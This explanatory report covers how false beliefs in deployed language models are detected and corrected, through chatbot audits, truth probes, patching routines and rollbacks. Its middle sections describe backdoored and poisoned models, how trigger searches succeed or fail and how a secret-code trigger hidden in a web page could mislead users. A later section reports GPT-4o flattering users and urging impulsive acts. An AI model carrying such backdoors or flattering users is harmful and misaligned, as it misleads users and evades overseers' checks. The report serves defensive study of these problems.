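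Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the Norwegian complaint, according to Jansen's October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Jansen argues that whether the GDPR applies to such an output depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional.

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts went further, finding that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in training its models, as Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports. One finding was that ChatGPT's users had no way to access, correct or delete their data. OpenAI had already retired the models concerned and begun masking names and phone numbers in its training data. It also agreed to explain better, within six months, how users can challenge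 the accuracy of an answer. None of the commitments Engadget lists requires the company to change what a trained model has learned about a person.

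## Detecting false beliefs in deployed models

Arve Hjalmar Holmen discovered ChatGPT's false story about him by asking it who he was. Many errors are found this way, when someone who already knows the right answer happens to ask the question. A question audit is a systematic version of this, in which an auditor puts a prepared list of questions to one or more models and scores the answers by a fixed rule.

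### Audits of false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has regularly audited the leading chatbots. It picks false claims spreading online that month and asks about each one in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) asked 11 chatbots about ten claims in all three ways and collected 330 answers.

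The best-known result came two months later, when NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims in 35 per cent of their answers in August, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard attributed both changes to the chatbots' new use of web search, which meant they no longer declined questions about recent news but often drew on unreliable pages.

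The table also includes the two months before August 2025, and all figures are percentages. For each August, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The "near doubling" depends heavily on the month chosen. A comparison with NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) would have shown a rise of only two points. Debunking also became more common between the two Augusts. NewsGuard's monthly reports use a "fail rate" that counts both repeated falsehoods and missing answers. That rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent over the year.

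With only ten claims a month, one convincing story can shift the total. In August 2025, according to the news site The Decoder, six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots pointed out the false premise. Across all 30 questions, they debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

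An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. For example, Meta AI treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real magazine story, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

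The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the falsehoods, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, which is fair, because a test made up of propaganda claims can't measure how often ordinary searches go wrong. It also objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, but this is a weaker point, since many readers will stop before they reach a late caveat.

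NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, and Bing no longer produces summaries for them. This stops the wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether Bing would handle similar questions any better. The same questions are also useless for a second test, so an auditor who plans to repeat a test should keep some questions private.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested how AI models' answers change when a correction appears online. Over five months, it put neutral questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT before and after publishing each of its fact checks, and found 39 major errors. It lists six errors made after publication. Five were earlier mistakes that continued, such as two Gemini models' claim that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. The sixth was new. Before the fact check, Grok wrongly attributed a remark about Britain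 to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and afterwards it denied that he was the mayor.

### Why the results don't form a trend

The results of 35 per cent false in August 2025 and about 25 per cent failed in July 2026 are not reliable evidence of progress, because the tests used different claims and partly different chatbots. NewsGuard, unlike NPR, included requests from people trying to spread a falsehood, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Full Fact's 39 errors are a count rather than a rate, and many of them concerned whether a picture or video was genuine.

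Even an exact repeat of the test would measure something different. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. A few weeks later, chatbots can find articles that debunk those claims, and the companies may have changed their systems.

These audits also don't separate what a model learned in training from what it has just read in search results. All the chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, and the false narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A model can't have learned a story that began after its training data ended, so many of the wrong answers must have come from the search results or from how the model interpreted them. Correcting the model's weights would not fix those answers. Blocking sources also has limits. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda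 sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

A single answer can mix current and outdated information. In *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, Sims reports that Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death in an answer that still called him the current pope. The date may have come from a web page and the description from older training data, though we can't confirm this from the answer alone.

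As with claims from the Pravda network, switching search off and asking again shows whether an error comes from the model's weights or from retrieved documents. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar study comparing fact-checking from built-in knowledge with fact-checking that used web search or selected evidence. If a model dates the Varne Bridge to 1926 only when search is on, the developer should look at the documents it retrieved. If it gives 1926 only when search is off, the error is in the weights and search masks it.

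### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a developer asks a corrected model n questions and finds no errors. If the model's true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of such a result is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit, the developer sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

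n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a service that answers a million such questions a day would give 10,000 wrong answers. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 clean answers.

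The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the questions at random from those the result is meant to cover, and that one answer reveals nothing about the next. Rewordings break the second assumption. If the developer asks about 30 facts in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the audit really contains 30 tests. The limit is then 3/30, or 10 per cent. For cases in between, a common approximation gives the effective number of questions as

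n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of wordings per fact and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings and r = 0.5, 300 questions count as about 55, and the limit is about 5.5 per cent. A clean audit contains no failures from which to estimate r, so the developer has to take it from an earlier test. Rewordings are still worth asking, because they show whether a correction extends beyond one sentence, but they add less statistical evidence than their number suggests.

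Adversarial questions violate the assumption of random choice, because testers write them to make the model fail and often use one failure to design the next. The share that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will see an error. Even if none succeed, an attacker might still do so by trying other wordings. If 1 per cent of possible wordings bring back the old answer, someone who tries 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

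A general audit is also unlikely to find one particular error. Three hundred random questions about history would almost certainly miss a false belief about the Varne Bridge. For obscure facts, developers depend on people to notice and report mistakes. DuckDuckGo, for example, asks its users to flag wrong answers.

### Noticing that an error has returned

A tester has to keep asking the same questions to notice a regression. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project that does this. Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

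The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation, but some of their answers changed from day to day. When asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several correctly answered 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Some errors came from the model's reasoning rather than from anything it had learned or read. Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the answer was wrong because the total included arrivals on 1 August.

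With this much daily variation, one wrong answer doesn't prove that a correction has failed, and one right answer doesn't prove that it has held. The tester needs to ask each question many times and compare the results with those from just after the repair. If an old error has returned in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

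If the model still gives its original answer, 1926, 5 per cent of the time, asking it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of revealing this, and a 95 per cent chance takes 59 tries. The tester should check for any wrong year, since models that lose an edit often give a third answer instead of the original one. The test set should also include tasks that depend on the date, because a model can give the right date when asked and still make wrong decisions in those tasks.

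When a hosted chatbot's answer changes, outsiders also usually can't tell whether the company has updated the model, the search has returned different pages, or the model has sampled another answer. The developer can test these explanations by holding the model and the documents fixed and asking again.

### Truth probes as monitors

A developer with access to the weights can also look for signs of a false belief inside the model. A truth probe, such as the linear ones that Slocum and colleagues used, takes the list of numbers h that the model produces at one layer after reading a statement, and calculates

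score = σ(w · h + b)

The developer fits w and b to statements already labelled true or false, and a score near 1 means "true".

The probe could help detect a correction that only suppresses an error. If a model answers "1936" but the probe gives a high score to "The Varne Bridge opened in 1926", the model may still hold the old belief. A developer could record the scores after a repair and check them again after each round of training. But training changes the model's internal numbers, so the developer has to confirm each time that the probe still works on ordinary facts.

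At best, a truth probe shows what a model treats as true, so it can't by itself reveal that the model is wrong about the world. A thoroughly learned falsehood should get a high score, as most of the claims implanted by Slocum and colleagues did. Claims given only in a prompt also scored high, so a high score for "1936" is weak evidence of a lasting correction.

Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes can also fail on sentences as simple as negations. Even a fairly accurate probe would raise many false alarms if the problem it looked for was rare. Suppose a probe checks 10,000 answers, 100 of which contradict what the model internally treats as true, and judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 contradictory answers and 990 of the others, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are real. Such a probe could help a developer decide which answers to check first, but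 it would be a poor basis for changing the model automatically.

### Looking for signs of poisoning

Poisoning detectors look for evidence that someone has tampered with a model. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behavior when a trigger appears in its input. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 models with backdoors, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label such requests as safe, or write negatively about a subject, but none of them planted a false fact.

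The defender in these tests has the weights and a particular behavior to look for, but no training data and no clean copy of the model. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, adding each to around 150 prompts and recording how often the unwanted behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that searched for a trigger using gradients never found the real one, though they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

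Even the success in half of the tests overstates what a real defender could do, because Hughes and colleagues included the trigger in the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the position used during training. A defender who had to test every two-token phrase made from 24,000 tokens would have 576 million candidates to try.

False alarms were common too. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a typical harmless token made the model comply with 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a test with Qwen3-4B, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the model's label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better.

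To reduce false alarms, the team measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the weights and the behavior. They then compared this coupling with and without each candidate:

ratio = (coupling with the candidate) / (coupling without it)

Planted triggers mostly had low ratios. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false alarms and almost no real triggers. However, the study's description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so the filter still needs to be tested on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

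For the backdoor most like a false belief, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special trigger word. Across the six base models, the strongest version of each did so in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers. A search through random tokens can't reveal this to someone who doesn't already suspect the target. A planted date for the Varne Bridge would be just as well hidden from such a search, though a single question about the bridge could expose it.

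Ordinary tests can sometimes help detect a backdoor. Backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to 10 points, while scores on three other general tests moved much less. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made models write negatively raised it. But measuring these shifts requires a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the defender in this benchmark doesn't have. A developer can compare a new version with the last one, but a company that downloads a model from a stranger often can't.

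### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem if the person who trains the model is dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions from cryptography. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application and so reverse the decision. If h̃ is the model with the backdoor, x is an application and the two possible decisions are 1 and −1, the key produces a nearly identical application x′ with

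h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results, which differ in what the tester can see:

- *The tester can only submit inputs.* A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
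- *The tester has the weights and the training data.* The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed procedure but tampers with its random numbers. The result assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are too hard to solve efficiently.

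The team also showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input may disable a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the defender has a good estimate of how large the attacker's changes are.

The second proof doesn't cover large language models, and neither result means that ordinary false beliefs are undetectable. The inputs that activate such a backdoor must be extremely rare in normal data. A model that tells everyone the Varne Bridge opened in 1926 fails this condition because ordinary questions trigger the error, but one that gives 1926 only when the prompt contains a secret code could meet it. Most users would get the right year, but an attacker might still mislead some by hiding the code in a web page that the model reads.

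The proofs also require a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor made by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable, because poisoned data tends to leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related restriction on attackers who can affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training has to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, with an error rate no higher than the attacker's error limit, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

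Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to finding out that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs a representative set of inputs that activate the backdoor and inputs that don't. Such examples usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident, so a defender may have none until the backdoor has caused harm.

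## Patching models as software is patched

Once someone has found a false belief, the developer has to decide how urgently to correct it, make the correction and check that it holds. Security engineers have long had a routine for doing the same with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) sets out the version recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. It describes patching as a normal part of doing business, like servicing a company's vehicles.

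In outline, someone reports a flaw in the software, the organisation ranks it, and engineers prepare a fix, test it, release it and check that it stays in place. A model developer could handle a false belief in the same way.

### One wrong date, step by step

A local historian notices that a chatbot dates the Varne Bridge to 1926 and sends the developer a page from the town archive. The developer's staff first try to reproduce the error by asking the question many times in several wordings, with web search on and off. They record which model gave each answer. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to keep a constantly updated inventory of their software. A model developer's inventory would list every version in service, including compressed and distilled ones, because each may have learned the same date.

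Next, the developer ranks the error. Souppaya and Scarfone think assessing every new flaw from scratch is unrealistic, so they recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each kind. Their guide has separate plans for routine patches, emergency patches, temporary measures while no patch exists, and systems that can't be patched. Accepting the risk is also an option if the likely harm is small.

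A wrong opening date can wait for the next routine update. But if the chatbot overstated the bridge's weight limit, a haulage company might send an overweight lorry across, so the developer should act the same day. The developer could add a line to the system prompt or block the answer with an output filter. The guide recommends setting a date for the permanent fix and another for removing the temporary one.

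To prepare the permanent fix, the developer researches the related facts, such as who was mayor in 1936, and trains the model on varied documents that give the right year. Testers then ask about the date in new wordings and about its consequences, such as the centenary. They also ask about other bridges, repeat the questions from all earlier repairs and run general tests, because a long series of edits can ruin a model even when the edited facts still look right. The old answer stays in use until this work is finished. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that testing can use a lot of staff time and still miss problems.

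For routine patches, they suggest a gradual release, perhaps to technical staff for a few days and then to volunteers for a few weeks. A chatbot company can similarly send a small share of its traffic to the corrected model. This should reveal broad damage, but it is a poor test of the correction itself, because hardly any of those users will ask about the Varne Bridge.

After release, engineers check that the patch is still installed, since a user may remove it or restoring a backup may bring back the old version. The model developer would likewise repeat the bridge questions each time the model is trained further, compressed or returned to an earlier version. Souppaya and Scarfone also caution against judging the effort by the percentage of flaws fixed, because the few that remain may be the most important.

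### Getting a report to the right developer

The historian may struggle even to report the error. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They concluded that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" that for software. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

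Most forms also ask only for the model's name, but developers told the team that to make a repair they need the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the user's location. If a user reported only that "the chatbot" gave the wrong year, the developer would have to guess which version to test.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A false belief could fit this definition, but four of the 12 systems accept only reports of vulnerabilities. The team also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Companies train on overlapping collections of web pages, so their models can pick up the same factual errors. Several companies' models may have learned the guidebook's date,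 and the historian would have to tell each company.

The team built its own system, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. A reporter fills in six required fields, with up to 30 available, and the software produces one report in a standard format that can go to several developers and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a public demonstration on 1 July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

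### Going back to an earlier version

If an update causes a new fault, the fastest remedy may be a rollback to the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

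By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This closely follows the guide's advice to use a temporary measure until a more reliable one is ready. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a system failure.

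None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

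False statements had received less scrutiny than deliberate misuse. OpenAI said it had used its tests for hallucination (made-up or false output) mainly to track progress and rarely to block a release. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when they were hard to measure.

A rollback helps only if an earlier version lacked the fault. If every version since pretraining has wrongly dated the Varne Bridge to 1926, the developer has no good version to restore. A rollback also discards whatever the update improved. The GPT-4o update included fresher data, so rolling it back may have revived some out-of-date answers. After a rollback, the developer therefore has to check which factual corrections were lost and make them again.

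### What EU law asks for after release

The EU's AI Act makes some of this maintenance a legal duty, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers will have to run post-market monitoring. Under the legal definition given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to tell when it needs immediate corrective or preventive action.

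These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and for the most capable models they include reporting serious incidents.

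The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrong date for a bridge does not qualify, but a wrong drug dose would if it led to a patient's death. A false accusation might count as a breach of fundamental rights if it breaks data protection law.

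Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise chatbots that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and will receive reports of serious incidents. The office can demand access to a system, order a company to comply within a set time, and impose fines or daily penalties.

Under the Act, a change made after release can count as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the high-risk rules and the provider did not foresee it in the system's original assessment. A provider that expects to correct its model regularly therefore has good reason to describe those corrections in that assessment.

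### Where a model differs from a program

A software patch changes particular lines of code, which engineers can read before and after the fix, and every copy that installs the patch gets the same change. Engineers can also compare a model's weights before and after a fix, but because each weight helps store many facts, they cannot tell from the difference which other answers will change.

Corrections to a model also carry over less reliably from one version to the next than software fixes do. Programmers normally build a new release on the repaired code, so a fix stays unless someone removes it. OpenAI says that each of its updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage after pretraining. Such training can weaken an earlier correction. A model trained from scratch doesn't start from its predecessor's weights, so edits to those weights don't carry over.

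A developer can correct a hosted model for every user at once by replacing the model on its own servers, which is easier than updating most software. Downloaded weights are harder to correct than most software because they have no built-in updater, and a change calculated for the original may not work on copies that people have fine-tuned, compressed or merged. The AI Act defines a recall as any measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, which no developer can do to a file on somebody else's computer.

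Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, designed a fix that customers can apply to their own copy of a model. The vendor trains a short series of artificial tokens, v, which the customer's software places before every prompt. The weights stay the same. In the first stage of training, the vendor chooses the v that maximises

Σ log P(y | v, x)

where x is a prompt and y is the answer that a better-behaved reference model gave to it. In the second stage, v is adjusted further so that the patched model prefers the reference model's answers to its own original ones. A patch of 50 tokens for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 contains only 0.003 per cent as many numbers as the model itself.

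The patches reduced toxic language and gender bias. A plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" helped little. Arif and colleagues did not test the method on false facts. To correct the bridge's date, the vendor would need a reference model that already answers "1936". The old date would also remain in the weights, and anyone could run the model without the patch.

Deliberate attacks make both kinds of repair hard to judge. Defences tested only against a fixed set of attacks have tended to fail against attackers who adapt to them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the standard tests of unlearning, which do not show whether a model would withstand a determined attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge.

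### Software is never finished either

A security engineer could reply that this comparison overstates how well software patching works, because patches also fail. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists several examples. In 2020, an incomplete fix to PyYAML, a tool for reading configuration files, left a flaw that could still let an attacker run code. Incomplete fixes also left vulnerabilities in Pillow, which processes images, and Django, which many websites run on. Souppaya and Scarfone write that a patch can create a new security problem while solving the old one. One of their principles is that problems are inevitable and organisations should prepare for them.

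On this view, repairing a model quickly can matter more than repairing it permanently. US federal agencies, for example, have two weeks to deal with a software vulnerability once the government's cybersecurity agency lists it as one that attackers are already exploiting.

As with software, a quick but imperfect fix for a false belief can prevent most of the harm, since much of the harm depends on how many people receive the wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose 100 times a day. If the only fix is a new model that arrives in 180 days, 18,000 people receive the wrong dose first. A line in the system prompt that takes one day to add and then prevents 90 per cent of the errors would reduce the total to 100 + 179 × 10 = 1,890. The developer should add the line and still release the new model.

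The reply is weaker on old fixes. Once engineers have repaired the flaw in PyYAML, later versions normally keep the repair, so the engineers can turn to new flaws. If a model's corrections keep wearing off, the developer has to redo them as well as fix new errors.

### How returning errors build up

A simple calculation shows what this does to the backlog. It is an illustration with invented rates, because nobody has measured them for a working product. New falsehoods appear at a rate of λ a month. The developer fixes active ones at rate c, and fixed ones return at rate r. If A is the number of active falsehoods and F the number currently fixed, then

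change in A per month = λ − cA + rF

Starting from none, A + F = λt after t months, because every falsehood so far is either active or fixed. Replacing F with λt − A gives

change in A per month = λ + rλt − (r + c)A

After the first few months, the solution settles close to

A ≈ rλt/(r + c) + λc/(r + c)²

The first term grows as long as r is above zero, while the second is constant. If ten new falsehoods appear each month (λ = 10), each takes an average of one month to fix (c = 1) and 5 per cent of the fixed ones return each month (r = 0.05), about 20 are active after 24 months. If fixes never failed, the number would stay at 10.

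| Case | Active after 24 months | Further growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes never fail (c = 1, r = 0) | 10.0 | 0 |
| Some fixes fail (c = 1, r = 0.05) | 20.5 | 0.48 |
| Half as many fail (c = 1, r = 0.025) | 15.4 | 0.24 |
| Repairs twice as fast (c = 2, r = 0.05) | 10.6 | 0.24 |

Halving the rate of return slows the growth as much as doubling the speed of repair, because the growth depends only on the ratio of r to c. Faster repair does not stop the growth, but it leaves fewer falsehoods active at any time, which supports the security engineer's argument.

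The workload grows too. In the second case, about 11 old errors return each month by the end of the second year, more than the ten new ones. The formula holds only if the developer can keep increasing its repairs to match. If the number of staff were fixed, the backlog would grow faster once new and returning errors exceeded what they could repair.

Some falsehoods will stop mattering, for instance because nobody asks about them any more. If 2 per cent of all falsehoods, active or fixed, stopped mattering each month, the backlog in the second case would eventually level off at about 33.

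Real errors are also unlikely to return at a steady rate. After 24 months, the developer in the second case has about 220 falsehoods under control. If it then replaces the model with one trained from scratch on the same uncorrected pages, nearly all of them could return on the same day. A stored list of corrections, with the documents and test questions for each, would at least save the developer from finding them all again.
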